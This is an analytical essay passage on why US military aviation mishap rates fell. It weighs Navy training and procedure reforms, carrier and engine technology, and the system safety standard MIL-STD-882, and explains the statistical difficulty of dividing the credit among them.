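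Robert Dunn is a retired vice admiral who flew for the Navy from 1952 to 1989 and once commanded its safety center. His book *Gear Up, Mishaps Down* (2017) covers the period up to 2000. He credits several reforms, which were introduced at different times and worked in different ways.

### Training pilots before they join a squadron

In the early 1950s a newly qualified pilot went straight to an operational squadron, which taught him to fly whatever aircraft it had. In a talk at the Pritzker Military Museum and Library, Dunn recalled that when he arrived at his first squadron, an officer asked if he was ready to fly, told him which aircraft to take and arranged to meet him over a bridge, all without a briefing. Experienced officers could be worse off than beginners, because many came from desk jobs where they had flown only a few hours a month in a slow twin-engine propeller aircraft. They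 now had to learn to fly a jet and lead other pilots in flight.

This informality became more dangerous with jets. Rubel (2010), a former naval aviator, explains in *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* that propeller aircraft had all worked in much the same way, so pilots could move between them easily. Jets flew faster, burned fuel quickly and handled differently from one another. Rubel attributes most mishaps of the period to aircrew error, although poor design often caused the error or made it worse.

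In March 1958 the Navy approved a replacement air group for each coast, a set of squadrons that trained people for the operational ones. A pilot went through instrument school, then classroom lessons on procedures, then a simulator course before he flew the new aircraft, in a two-seat version if there was one. The groups trained maintenance crews as well. The Navy also moved all the aircraft of one type to a single base on each coast, so that simulators, spare parts and skilled mechanics were in the same place.

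The Navy had run similar training groups in the Second World War but dropped them soon afterwards. Dunn thinks a December 1957 letter may have revived the idea. In it, the admiral in charge of naval air training compared the Air Force's carefully organized training for its new fighters with the Navy's much worse experience.

After the first year, the Navy compared pilots trained in the replacement groups with pilots trained in their own squadrons. Across six types of jet, 28 percent of the pilots had trained in the replacement groups.

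| Fiscal year 1959 | Share of pilots involved in a pilot-factor accident |
|---|---|
| Trained by a replacement group | 1 in 24 (4.2 percent) |
| Trained by their own squadron | 1 in 9 (11.1 percent) |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, the new training cut the risk of such an accident by about 62 percent. The evidence is unusually good because both groups flew the same six aircraft types in the same year, so a general improvement in engines or carriers would have helped both.

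But the study counted pilots instead of flying hours. A pilot who finished training in March had only four months left in the fiscal year, and so less time to have an accident. If the replacement-trained pilots did half as much squadron flying as the others, their 1 in 24 would be equivalent to 1 in 12, and the reduction would shrink from 62 percent to 25 percent. The Navy may also have sent different kinds of pilots through the new course. The training probably prevented accidents, but the size of the effect is uncertain, as is the Navy's estimate that the program had already saved $40 million.

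### Standard procedures and standard maintenance

Training everyone in one place works only if the instructors agree on what to teach. According to Dunn, an admiral discovered that East Coast pilots of the A-4 Skyhawk attack jet landed on carriers with the speed brakes closed, while West Coast pilots landed with them open. The admiral's question about this difference, which nobody had planned, helped start the move toward standardization.

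In 1961 the Navy introduced NATOPS (Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization), which set out one approved way to operate each type of aircraft, including in an emergency. A crew with a failing engine could then follow steps that others had worked out and tested, and two people who had never flown together would know what to expect from each other. NATOPS also made accident investigation more useful, because once investigators found a better procedure, the Navy could change the manual for every squadron.

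Many pilots disliked NATOPS. Rubel quotes a 1961 Navy magazine article that tried to reassure readers who feared standard procedures would stop pilots thinking for themselves. John Mahaffey's review of Dunn's *Gear Up, Mishaps Down* in Strategic Studies Quarterly gives another example of this argument. Mahaffey's father was a NATOPS officer, and his colleagues gave him a homemade tomahawk inscribed "NATOPS is a tool, not a weapon." Procedures can only prevent accidents if crews follow them, so the benefit must have come more slowly than the date of the first manual suggests.

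Maintenance had depended just as much on individuals. One chief petty officer in Dunn's account kept his squadron's maintenance information in a green notebook in his back pocket, and a colleague said the squadron would have been in deep trouble if he had lost it. Under that system, a missed inspection could easily go unnoticed. The Navy's test center at Patuxent River introduced standard inspection sheets in 1954. By 1959, Dunn says, the Navy had a comprehensive maintenance program, in which specialist maintenance officers replaced pilots who had done the job in addition to flying.

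The U.S. Naval Institute (1973) gives a later date, saying that "personality oriented" maintenance ended in March 1964, when 40 experienced officers and chiefs met in Norfolk to design a standard system. They hurried partly because senior Pentagon officials were about to impose the Air Force's system on them. Both accounts can be right, since Dunn says the 1959 program kept expanding. But if the Navy had no truly standard system until 1964, standard maintenance can explain only part of the improvement in the six years before.

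### The safety center and the use of accident reports

Dunn ranks the safety center as the most important change, ahead of the replacement groups. In the early 1950s the Navy's flight safety branch consisted of six officers who reviewed accidents, kept files on the pilots involved and sent out bulletins and posters. In 1951 the Navy moved this work from the Pentagon to Norfolk, and Dunn says squadrons elsewhere ignored it.

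That changed in 1953. Captain James Flatley, a Second World War fighter ace, took charge, and then a Marine transport crashed after taking off from Whiting Field in Florida, killing 40 of the 42 student officers and five of the six crew on board. Flatley was unhappy with the accident report and sent the Chief of Naval Operations a 64-page letter about the state of naval aviation safety. Rubel credits the letter with organizational changes that did much to change the culture. Investigators never determined the cause of the crash, so the crash's influence did not come from fixing a faulty part.

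A safety center prevents accidents indirectly. One squadron might see a certain failure once in five years and treat it as bad luck, while an office that receives every squadron's reports can spot the pattern and warn everyone. Any accident this prevents will look like the work of the engineer, instructor or mechanic who acted on the warning. Dunn's first-place ranking of the safety center, which he had commanded, is therefore almost impossible to check.

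Dunn also credits a change in who chose squadron commanders. Pentagon officers had often given the jobs to people they knew, until the Navy moved the decision to its personnel bureau. As an example of the old system, Dunn describes a practice attack near Hawaii in which his commanding officer led four aircraft toward the wrong island. Dunn broke radio silence to stop him. The squadron's operations officer, who had wanted the commander to bomb the wrong island, later scolded Dunn for speaking up.

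### Angled decks, and how the dates fit

On a straight carrier deck, an aircraft that missed the arresting wires ran into a barrier or the aircraft parked ahead. An angled deck points the landing area off to one side, so a pilot who misses the wires can accelerate, take off and try again. The US Navy adopted two British inventions, the angled deck and a mirror system that used lights to show pilots whether they were too high or too low.

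The new decks and landing aids could lower the whole Navy's mishap rate only so far, because about 80 percent of naval flying, by Dunn's estimate, did not take place from carriers. Suppose carrier flying made up 20 percent of the hours and was four times as dangerous per hour as the rest. It would then have caused half of all mishaps, and the Navy would have had to eliminate every carrier mishap to halve the overall rate. Carrier flying certainly was more dangerous, but the new equipment could not have prevented every carrier accident, so it must have shared the credit with something that also worked ashore.

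In a special issue on risk, the Naval Safety Center lists four initiatives that significantly lowered the mishap rate: the angled deck, NATOPS, the Fresnel lens (a later version of the landing lights) and arresting gear on airfields, which stops an aircraft that would otherwise run off the runway. The list does not include the replacement groups, which Dunn ranks second.

The dates also limit what each change can explain:

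| Change | When it arrived | Years between 1958 and 1963 it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Flatley's report and a stronger safety center | From 1953 | All six |
| Angled decks and other basic carrier modernization | Complete by 1959 | All six, especially the early ones |
| Replacement air groups | 1958 | Most, increasingly as graduates joined squadrons |
| Maintenance program | 1959, with a standard system only in 1964 | The later years, in part |
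| NATOPS | 1961 | About the last two |
| Television recording of carrier landings | On all attack carriers by early 1963 | About the last one |

The carrier date comes from the Naval History and Heritage Command's *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995*, and the television date from a copy of the Navy's chronology on HistoryCentral. The changes overlapped, so the six-year total cannot show which mattered most. NATOPS, which is famous among naval aviators, came too late to have started the decline.

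Measuring from 1958 also leaves out earlier improvement. The Naval Safety Center says naval aviation lost 574 aircraft and 406 people in 1956, before the first replacement group opened. Aircraft losses were 26 percent lower than in 1954, and deaths were 24 percent lower. Aircraft losses had therefore fallen by about 14 percent a year, faster than the roughly 11 percent a year needed to halve a rate over six years. The comparison is rough because the 1954 and 1956 figures are counts, not rates, and the Navy may have flown less after the Korean War. Still, Dunn's six years may have continued an improvement that was already under way.

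Early credit would then go to Flatley's reforms, the first angled decks and experience with jets. None of these was a system safety program as the later standard defined it, so the rival view could still be right even if the years Dunn emphasizes were less exceptional than he thinks.

### Engines, instruments and experience with jets

Both services had to learn how to build and fly jets at the same time. Rubel lists features that nobody in 1946 knew a fast jet needed, including duplicate hydraulic systems, powered controls with artificial feel, automatic damping of unwanted motion and ejection seats. Manufacturers built a jet, the Navy discovered its defects, and the manufacturers corrected them in the next design. This fly-fix-fly process, applied to whole generations of aircraft, made new designs safer without any contract requiring hazard analysis.

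Early jet engines were unreliable and slow to respond. A pilot who sank too low while approaching a carrier needed more thrust at once, and could hit the ship while waiting for it. Fuel was another danger. In 1950, during the Korean War, a staff tried to move 64 Panther jets from one carrier to another in bad weather and heavy seas. The aircraft began running out of fuel with no airfield ashore to use, and the crews wrecked some while getting them aboard. Better engines, in-flight refueling and better planning would each have reduced the losses that day.

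Bad engines continued to destroy aircraft long after the 1950s. The F-14's early engines were prone to stalls, in which the airflow through the engine breaks down. The two engines sat about nine feet apart, so losing thrust on one side could swing the aircraft into a flat spin from which the crew could not recover. One popular account blames these engines for the loss of some 40 aircraft. Even if the true number is half that, it is more than the number of aircraft that supporters of system safety have shown the F-14's safety program saved. That program covered the airframe, so the case suggests that a good engine can matter more than a good analysis of the aircraft around it.

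Rubel dates the end of the Navy's jet transition to the late 1980s. He says the mishap rate of its jets did not fall to the Air Force's level until 1988, as the F/A-18 Hornet arrived in large numbers. Between 1949 and 1988, the Navy and Marine Corps lost almost 12,000 aircraft of all types and more than 8,500 aircrew. Rubel overstates the losses of one fighter, the F-8 Crusader. Of 1,261 Crusaders, 1,106 were involved in mishaps, and he writes as if all 1,106 were destroyed, although an aircraft can fly again after some mishaps.

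The F/A-18's low mishap rate is weaker evidence for crediting technology than it seems, because the aircraft also had a system safety program. Supporters of system safety cite a problem with the aircraft's hot-air ducts as one the program caught. Both explanations apply to the F/A-18, so its low mishap rate cannot be evidence for only one of them.

A simpler explanation is that the services stopped introducing so many new aircraft. Rubel counts 22 Navy fighters that first flew between 1945 and 1959, and only five in the next 46 years. The Navy ordered some of the early ones into production before it had finished testing them. Dunn shows that first flights of all naval aircraft fell similarly, from 28 in the 1950s, and points out that the safety record follows this trend. Fewer new types meant fewer undiscovered defects and more pilots who knew their aircraft well. The parallel is weak statistical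 evidence, because anything that fell steadily over those fifty years would track the mishap rate. Also, in Dunn's own six years the rate halved while squadrons were flying Crusaders, Phantoms and Vigilantes, which were among the hardest aircraft in the fleet to fly.

A more recent example comes from the Air Force, which lost only two crewed aircraft to flight mishaps in fiscal 2014 while flying the oldest fleet in its history, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. So few losses in an aging fleet suggest that new designs were not the main source of safety, and that decades of retrofits and experience had made up for the fleet's age.

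The effect of better instruments is harder to judge from the mishap rate, because the services used them to do more dangerous flying. Dunn says that most squadrons in the early 1950s did their "night" flying at twilight or under a full moon. Today crews routinely fly at night and in bad weather. If instruments make a night flight far safer but pilots then fly at night much more often, the overall rate shows only part of the benefit. Dunn also credits simulators, but says nobody has been able to determine how much they improve flight safety.

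### Why the Air Force improved first

The Air Force's mishap rate was below 10 by 1959, while the Navy was still in the middle of its reforms. Rubel attributes much of the difference to organization and culture. The Air Force created a flight safety directorate with 525 people, while the Navy's first equivalent had 25. The Air Force also punished crews after mishaps when investigators could show that they were at fault. Rubel adds that naval aviators were reluctant to copy anything from a service that had recently tried to take over their missions. Mahaffey finds the same "not invented here" attitude in Dunn's book.

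This comparison helps test whether maturing jet engines alone explain the improvement in safety. Both services had access to the same American engine industry, so engines alone should have improved their records at a similar pace. Yet in 1975 the naval rate was still more than two and a half times the Air Force's. Carrier operations and the Navy's mix of aircraft explain some of that gap. But the letter of December 1957 linked the Navy's worse experience with new jets to its loosely supervised training, which suggests that at least one senior officer at the time thought organization also contributed to the gap.

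But the directorate's size does not measure its effect. Punishing crews might have made pilots more careful or less honest with investigators. The directorate also sponsored the early conferences on subsystem safety, so it was not purely an accident investigation office.

### The F-111's stall inhibitor

A retrofit can give a clearer result than a change in training, because one device targets one kind of accident. The F-111, an Air Force bomber, would stall like any airplane if the pilot raised the nose too far relative to the oncoming air. The wings then produced too little lift, and the aircraft could go out of control. In 1966 NASA recommended a stall inhibitor, which keeps the aircraft from reaching that angle, but the Air Force did not finish installing it across the fleet until 1981. Between those years, 18 F-111s crashed after going out of control. Afterwards there were almost no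 such losses.

Eighteen losses in 15 years is 1.2 a year. At that rate, the Air Force would have expected 12 more in the next ten years, and the probability of having at most one by chance would have been less than 1 in 10,000. Chance is therefore not a serious explanation. Pilots had also learned more about how the aircraft stalled, but this would probably have reduced the losses gradually. Because the device was also installed gradually, comparing aircraft with and without it in the same year would give stronger evidence of its effect.

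The story does not work well as evidence against system safety, though, because NASA identified the hazard and proposed a remedy in 1966 without needing those 18 crashes to reveal it, as a system safety engineer is supposed to do. The remedy was also of the right kind, since it changed the aircraft instead of adding a warning to the flight manual. The Air Force then failed to act for 15 years, in effect accepting the remaining risk. Its system safety specification had covered modifications and retrofits since June 1966, so calling the device a retrofit does not put it outside the system safety process.

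The case is therefore best read as evidence that fixing a known hazard saves aircraft, no matter who found the hazard. It also shows that an analysis does little good until the fix is funded and approved.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Air Force began installing an automatic ground collision avoidance system in its F-16 fighters in 2014. The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until almost the last moment so it does not interfere with a pilot flying low on purpose. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his F-16 out of the resulting dive.

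This technology provides more direct evidence of prevented accidents than any other in this debate, because the aircraft records its path and analysts can calculate whether it would have hit the ground. By the early 2020s the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, credited the system with saving about a dozen aircraft. Some of those pilots might have recovered at the last instant without it, though not any who had blacked out.

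The system's dozen saves in about eight years average 1.5 a year. The Air Force averaged 18.5 Class A flight mishaps a year around the time the system was introduced, so without it the total might have been about 8 percent higher. That is a large effect for one device on one type of fighter, but even these well-documented saves explain only a small part of a decline of more than 90 percent, most of which had already happened by then.

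This example also shows how poorly the usual categories fit. Engineers used software to prevent pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground, a type of operator mishap that sounds like a problem for trainers. Automatic safety devices also rank high in system safety's own order of preference.

### How far to trust the participants

Most of this history comes from people who took part in it. Dunn commanded the safety center, and Rubel, who dates the end of the jet transition to the arrival of the F/A-18, commanded a strike fighter squadron. Their experience helps them explain how each reform worked, but it also gives them a reason to remember the reforms as successful. Accounts that credit system safety have the same problem, because they were also written by participants.

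When the Air Force mishap rate hit a record low in 2006, the service's safety chief told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cause was a major emphasis on safety, from the defense secretary down to the squadrons. The rate had risen again by 2008. Leaders may have stopped paying attention, but 2006 may also have been a lucky year, so the record low alone doesn't show that the emphasis on safety worked.

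Dunn is more cautious about newer programs, such as the Navy's "culture workshops," which examine attitudes inside a squadron. The Navy adopted them after an F-14 crashed into houses in Nashville in 1996, killing both crew members and three people on the ground. It was the squadron's fourth major mishap in about a year. The Air National Guard had already credited the workshops with halving its own mishaps, but Dunn thought it was too early to tell if they worked. The older reforms have a longer record, but most of the evidence for them is still that the mishap rate was high before them and lower afterwards.

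The replacement groups are the main exception, because the 1959 study compared pilots within a single year. It supports the rival view with one measured effect on a common kind of accident, at a time when the naval accident rate was falling quickly and system safety requirements did not yet exist. No comparable evidence supports the rankings of the safety center, NATOPS or the maintenance program, even if they plausibly reduced accidents.

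Mahaffey draws a different lesson from Dunn's book. He thinks politics in many ways drove naval flight safety more than technology or culture did, because competition with the Air Force for the nuclear mission pushed the Navy into heavier aircraft and larger carriers. The same competition had helped cause the losses by rushing difficult jets into service.

In his talk at the Pritzker Military Museum and Library, Dunn credited other factors besides his reforms. He put his reforms in the top group, and flight surgeons, simulators and the study of human error in a second. He then added system safety, aircraft design and better equipment, which he called very important but common to all aviation.

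## The case that no one can say how much each contributed

A third view is that nobody can say how much of the decline in mishap rates came from system safety and how much from other causes, because the evidence does not exist. People who hold this view can still think that system safety works. Jones, for example, tried hardest to measure its effect and failed, but still wanted the Navy to spend more on it.

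### Jones's attempt to measure the benefit

Jones took up the problem because a joint panel of the services' system safety specialists and the safety department of the Naval Air Systems Command, which buys the Navy's aircraft, had asked for an analysis of whether system safety was cost-effective. She made that her main question. She also asked whether anyone could measure the effectiveness of system safety at all, what safety changes cost once an aircraft was in service, and whether the Navy was managing its programs efficiently.

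She read the literature on system safety and cost-benefit analysis, interviewed specialists, and spent a week visiting three Navy commands: the Naval Air Systems Command in Washington, the Naval Air Engineering Center in New Jersey, and the Naval Air Test Center in Maryland. She thought the right analysis would have compared costs and mishap statistics across several aircraft programs, which could have shown whether aircraft with better-funded safety work crashed less often. She couldn't make that comparison because the contracts lacked the cost figures.

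The value of the benefits was uncertain too, even when a program had definitely saved an aircraft. The Naval Safety Center valued a P-3C patrol aircraft at its original price of $14.8 million, but Aviation Week put the replacement cost at $54.1 million, more than three and a half times as much.

Jones then suggested measuring the benefit another way, by adding system safety to a scoring model from a Pentagon engineering guide. The model gives a proposed weapon points out of 100 for qualities such as schedule, cost and performance. But officials and users choose the weights by judgment, and the curves that turn a design's features into points often begin as "purely arbitrary". The score would reflect how much the people running a project valued safety and wouldn't measure how many aircraft the safety work had saved.

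One of Jones's arguments for system safety is circular. A 1981 presidential order barred federal agencies from issuing regulations unless the potential benefits outweighed the costs. Jones reasoned that the benefits of system safety should be presumed to exceed its costs because the Defense Department had made it official policy. But MIL-STD-882 predates the order by 12 years, and a requirement to weigh costs and benefits doesn't show that officials did so correctly.

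She wrote at the end that the thesis "did not answer the primary and subsidiary research questions." She blamed this mainly on a lack of adequate data and recommended that another student continue the work. She still believed that system safety paid for itself, partly because of a comparison between fighters.

Jones's failure is only moderate evidence that the question cannot be answered. She was one student with a week of visits. A team with access to the contractors' accounts might have recovered the costs, but it would still have had trouble measuring the benefits. Jones points out that reliability engineers can measure the average time between failures and maintenance engineers can measure repair time, while system safety has no equally obvious measure. She thought this was probably the main technical reason why system safety had struggled for support. The Navy was then debating whether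 to lower its mishap rate further through more safety-conscious pilots or better technology, and she asked why it was not considering system safety as another option.

### Too few accidents to learn from

Miholick's 1985 study drew on a much longer record, covering Air Force mishaps since 1947, but Miholick also could not say how much each factor contributed. Miholick called the reasons for the long decline "far too numerous to describe in detail," and, having ruled out the higher damage threshold as the cause of the sharp drop in 1983, attributed that drop to something "not detectable from mishap data."

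It is reasonable to say that no one can tell how much a successful safety measure contributed to lower mishap rates, because mishap reports describe the flights that went wrong. If a new procedure or a better fuel valve stops one kind of accident, the reports can show that this kind has become rarer, but usually not why.

As flying became safer, the number of Class A flight mishaps in the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force fell from 309 in fiscal 1975 to 76 in 1995, which left less data to analyze. The services' own statisticians told GAO that there were so few mishaps that it was difficult to draw inferences or to find correlations between mishap rates and anything else. In 1994, for example, an Air Force report found no direct correlation between mishaps and the pace of operations, but the next year an Air Force panel reported some evidence of a connection.

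Suppose two fleets fly the same hours on the same missions, and only one had system safety programs. The table gives rough estimates of how many mishaps an analyst would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in mishap rates, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| True effect of system safety on the mishap rate | Mishaps needed, both fleets together | Years of data at the 1975 level | Years of data at the 1995 level |
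|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent lower | about 74 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 percent lower | about 640 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 percent lower | about 2,800 | 9 | 37 |

If system safety had halved the mishap rate, the effect would have been easy to detect. A study of one service or a few years could easily have missed an effect of 10 or 20 percent. But GAO counted 3,828 mishaps from 1975 to 1995, enough to detect even the smallest effect in the table. The statisticians' complaint is therefore only part of the explanation. The larger problem is that there were never two matching fleets, one with system safety and one without, to compare.

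Small numbers also make successes look more certain than they are. GAO describes a study of the OH-58 helicopter that the Army conducted after mishaps increased. The Army found that a disproportionate number had happened at night and involved human error, so it began scoring the risk of each night mission beforehand. Mishaps then fell, and the Army credited the new system. The Army may have been right, but it had acted because mishaps were unusually frequent, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a more normal one even if nothing is done.

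### Why the credit is hard to divide

**Prevented accidents leave no record.** The benefit of fixing a hazard on the drawing board depends on two things that nobody observes:

**Aircraft saved = chance that nobody else would have caught the hazard × aircraft it would have destroyed before a retrofit**

Suppose the F-14 project fixed all 133 of its reported hazards. If each had a 10 percent chance of otherwise going unnoticed, and each unnoticed hazard would have destroyed 0.02 aircraft on average, the program saved about a quarter of one aircraft. With figures of 50 percent and 0.2, it saved about 13. Neither pair of assumptions is absurd, but the second estimate is 50 times the first.

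Flight recordings can show how much the F-16's ground collision avoidance system contributed, but they can't show how much was contributed by removing hazards during design, because the more dangerous aircraft was never built.

**The requirement left no comparison group.** From 1969 it covered every new program in every service, so the aircraft without a system safety program were nearly all older designs, with older engines and instruments. The Pentagon could have learned more by delaying the requirement for some new projects, chosen at random. Even then, there were probably too few new designs for a precise answer.

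**The causes changed together.** A statistical model can estimate each cause's effect only if the causes vary separately. If system safety, training and engines all improve over the same years, a model that attributes most of the decline in mishap rates to any one of them will fit the data about equally well.

Better data alone would not settle how much each measure contributed, because the shares can depend on the order in which the measures are counted. Suppose the mishap rate is 10, and better training and safer design would each halve it. Together they would bring it down to 2.5, a fall of 7.5. Counting training first credits it with 5 of that 7.5, or two-thirds. Counting design first leaves training with 2.5, or one-third, even though the two measures are equally effective.

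A clearer question is how much higher the rate would be today without system safety. In this example it would be 5 instead of 2.5, whichever measure came first, so the question has one answer. The services would still need to estimate that number.

### Whether anyone has tested safety methods

The gaps in the military record matter more because researchers have mostly not shown elsewhere that hazard analysis prevents accidents. *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation* (Rae, Nicholson and Alexander, 2010) classified two years of papers from a system safety conference. A few reported observations and evaluated them well. Many more offered unevaluated guidance on how to do safety work, and most of these gave too little information for anyone to evaluate the guidance later.

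Ten years later the situation had not improved much, according to *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020). Rae and colleagues argue that the field has no empirical basis for preferring one way of managing safety to another. One of their examples is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. Regulators in aviation, rail, nuclear power and other industries rely on safety cases, and researchers have discussed them since the 1990s, but little or no research has investigated whether they make systems safer. Rae and colleagues also warn against using accidents to test theories, because accidents are rare and each one is complicated enough to fit several explanations.

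Safety standards have also lacked testing. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway report on a 2014 workshop about standards for safety-critical software, such as the one for software in airliners. They write that little is known about whether these standards work, or even what "work" should mean. They regard relying on an untested standard as an experiment, and think anyone is unlikely to learn much from it without planned data collection.

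Graydon and Holloway also answer a defense that closely resembles the case for MIL-STD-882. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson had claimed that standards-based approaches had dramatically lowered accident rates in industries such as aviation. They call this "argument from history" unconvincing, because a company's carefulness might lead it both to follow the standard and to build safe systems. Nobody had measured the correlation between following a standard and safety, and it would be hard to measure because standards change and some assessors are more lenient than others. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would go on building acceptably safe software even without the standards.

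McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, says it is not feasible to show a correlation between standards and accidents, because software also depends on engineers' skill, management, tools and money, and companies interpret the same standard differently. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows for military aircraft. McDermid was writing about software that is supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours, while a fighter fleet with several mishaps per 100,000 hours produces far more accidents to study.

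Accident rates have also fallen in many industries where safety analysis was poor. McDermid and Rae (2014), in *How did systems get so safe without adequate analysis methods?*, point out that engineers still use decades-old techniques designed for much simpler systems, and often apply them badly. Something other than good analysis may have caused much of the improvement, or perhaps even mediocre analysis is enough to catch the worst hazards. Either way, a long decline in accidents is weak evidence that the analysis was good.

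Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues write in *Understanding Safety Engineering Practice* that many efforts to improve safety engineering seem to have been largely ineffective, perhaps because they did not address the real obstacles.

Evidence for training, the main rival explanation, is also weak in civilian workplaces. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) summarizes 53 reviews of workplace safety measures. Of 90 evaluations of safety training, only three measured accident or injury rates. Most studies of workplace safety measured outcomes such as attitudes and safety culture, without establishing that changes in these lead to fewer injuries. Next to these studies, the Navy's 1959 comparison of pilots looks unusually good despite its flaws. The foundation also cautions that a lack of evidence that a measure works is not evidence that it doesn't,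 which applies equally to system safety.

### What evidence could still set limits

The reply to all this is that someone who cannot measure a share exactly may still be able to say that it is below a half, or above zero. Several kinds of evidence could narrow the range:

| Evidence | How it limits the answer |
|---|---|
| Dates of the decline | A program cannot have prevented accidents before its aircraft flew, so earlier improvement had other causes. |
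| Causes of mishaps | Design work can remove only the accidents that design can influence. |
| Records of the work done | A program that a contractor never properly carried out deserves little credit. |
| Similar aircraft with and without a program | A large effect should be visible even in an imperfect comparison. |
| Documented catches | Hazards that others had clearly missed make a contribution of zero implausible. |

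These limits are not perfectly firm. System safety may deserve some credit for a fall in pilot error, for instance. The safety director of the Naval Air Systems Command told Jones that system safety could reduce pilot error as well as material failures, if safety engineers worked with the specialists who design controls and displays for human use.

Limits on system safety's effect can also be combined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better design could have prevented 30 percent of mishaps, safety engineers would find half of the hazards responsible, and projects would fix half of those. System safety would then lower the mishap rate by 7.5 percent. Even if every hazard were found and fixed, the rate would fall by only 30 percent. Researchers could estimate each of the three percentages separately.

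The share of hazards that engineers find is the easiest to study by experiment. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016), 21 students applied three methods of hazard analysis to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Two were traditional, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis. The third, a newer method called STPA, identified more distinct software safety requirements but took inexperienced analysts longer. The students were not professionals, and a longer list of requirements may not mean fewer accidents. Still, the experiment compared the methods directly, which is not possible with the mishap record.

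A similar experiment could test the kind of work that MIL-STD-882 requires. Researchers could give engineers the original drawings of old aircraft whose design faults later caused crashes, and count how many faults they find. The engineers would have to be unfamiliar with the crashes. Some of the drawings should be of parts that never caused trouble, to show how often engineers raise false alarms. The F-14's radar cooling system would be a good test, because the aircraft's safety program missed the fire hazard in it.

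## When the decline came and which kinds of accident fell

System safety can account for only part of the decline in the Air Force's mishap rate, because much of the decline came before any contract required system safety work. The rate fell from 44.22 in 1947 to 8.2 by the end of the 1950s, and then to 1.77 in 1984. The drop before the end of the 1950s was 85 percent of the whole decline in absolute terms, or 52 percent on a logarithmic scale.

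### Two ways to measure the early decline

By the end of the 1950s, the rate had fallen by 36 points, 85 percent of its eventual 42.5-point decline.

The other way is to compare ratios. The rate fell by a factor of 5.4 up to the end of the 1950s, and by a further factor of 4.6 up to 1984. Those factors are nearly equal, so each period produced about half of the proportional decline. Logarithms give the exact share, because they turn factors into amounts that can be added:

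**Share of proportional decline = ln(44.22 ÷ 8.2) ÷ ln(44.22 ÷ 1.77) = 1.69 ÷ 3.22 = 52 percent**

| Point reached | Air Force rate | Share of absolute decline to 1984 | Share of proportional decline to 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the 1950s | 8.2 | 85% | 52% |
| Start of the 1960s | 6.3 | 89% | 61% |
| End of the 1960s | 4.0 | 95% | 75% |
| Start of the 1970s | 3.0 | 97% | 84% |

The proportional scale is better for judging causes, because a safety measure usually prevents some fraction of the accidents that would otherwise happen. A better fuel valve that prevented one mishap in ten would remove more than four mishaps per 100,000 hours when the rate is 44, but fewer than 0.2 when the rate is 1.77. The absolute scale would therefore make almost anything introduced after 1960 look unimportant.

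The Air Force first required system safety work on aircraft in September 1963. Few aircraft designed under that rule could have been flying before the end of the decade, so the start of the 1970s is a reasonable dividing line. By then 84 percent of the proportional decline had happened. System safety and all other causes together account for the remaining 16 percent. Extending the series to 2013, when the rate was 1.13, raises that remainder to 27 percent.

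Neither figure is a strict upper limit, because some manufacturers probably analyzed hazards before their contracts required it, and because the calculation assumes that the rate would otherwise have stayed level. If faster aircraft and more dangerous missions would have raised the rate, system safety could have prevented more accidents than the recorded decline suggests.

### The plateau after MIL-STD-882

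The Air Force's figures for the 1970s are hard to reconcile with the view that the system safety requirement lowered the mishap rate. The rate fell by about 13 percent a year from 1947 to 1959 and by about 5 percent a year during the 1960s. The Defense Department issued MIL-STD-882 in July 1969, and over the next decade the rate fell only from 3.0 to 2.9, or less than half a percent a year.

Supporters can reply that the new rule had hardly reached the fleet. Banas lists 3 Naval Air Systems Command projects that included system safety work in 1969, 10 in 1970, 20 in 1972 and 43 in 1976. The F-14 contract was the Navy's first to require such work, and contracts for the S-3A antisubmarine aircraft and a system for transmitting data in flight followed the same year. If an aircraft takes most of a decade to go from contract to widespread service, the benefits of this work should appear in the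 1980s.

Banas's count somewhat overstates how fast the change was, because many of the projects were not aircraft. The list includes the Phoenix and Harpoon missiles, target drones, engines and radio equipment. Some of these could still affect aircraft accidents, but a safer target drone does not lower the accident rate of crewed aircraft. The F-18 was on the list by the mid-1970s but, by Rubel's account, did not arrive in large numbers until the late 1980s.

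The delay is a good explanation for why MIL-STD-882 had no visible effect in the 1970s. It is less convincing for the Air Force's own specification, which was six years older, because aircraft from contracts signed in the mid-1960s should have been in service for much of the decade. Either there were too few of them to affect the total, or their safety programs had a small effect, or something else was making flying more dangerous at the same time.

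### What new designs could have contributed by 1984

The size of a turnover effect depends on how many of the fleet's mishaps involve new designs and how much safer the requirement made those designs:

**Fall in fleet rate = new designs' share of mishaps without the requirement × reduction in their rate**

Suppose that without the requirement, old and new aircraft would both have had a rate of 3.0, and that new designs flew 40 percent of the hours by 1984. If the requirement made new designs 30 percent safer, their rate would have been 2.1. The fleet's rate would then have been 2.64 (60 percent of 3.0 plus 40 percent of 2.1), which is 12 percent lower. The actual rate fell 41 percent, from 3.0 to 1.77, so on these assumptions the requirement explains less than a third of the improvement after 1970 and only about 4 percent of the proportional decline since 1947.

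Other assumptions give a wide range of answers:

| New designs' share of mishaps | Fall if the requirement made them 30% safer | Fall if 50% safer | Fall if they never had a mishap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 12% | 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 18% | 30% | 60% |

Even if new aircraft had never crashed, a 40 percent share would have been too small to produce the whole 41 percent fall. Older aircraft must therefore have become safer too, unless new designs accounted for well over 40 percent of the fleet's mishaps.

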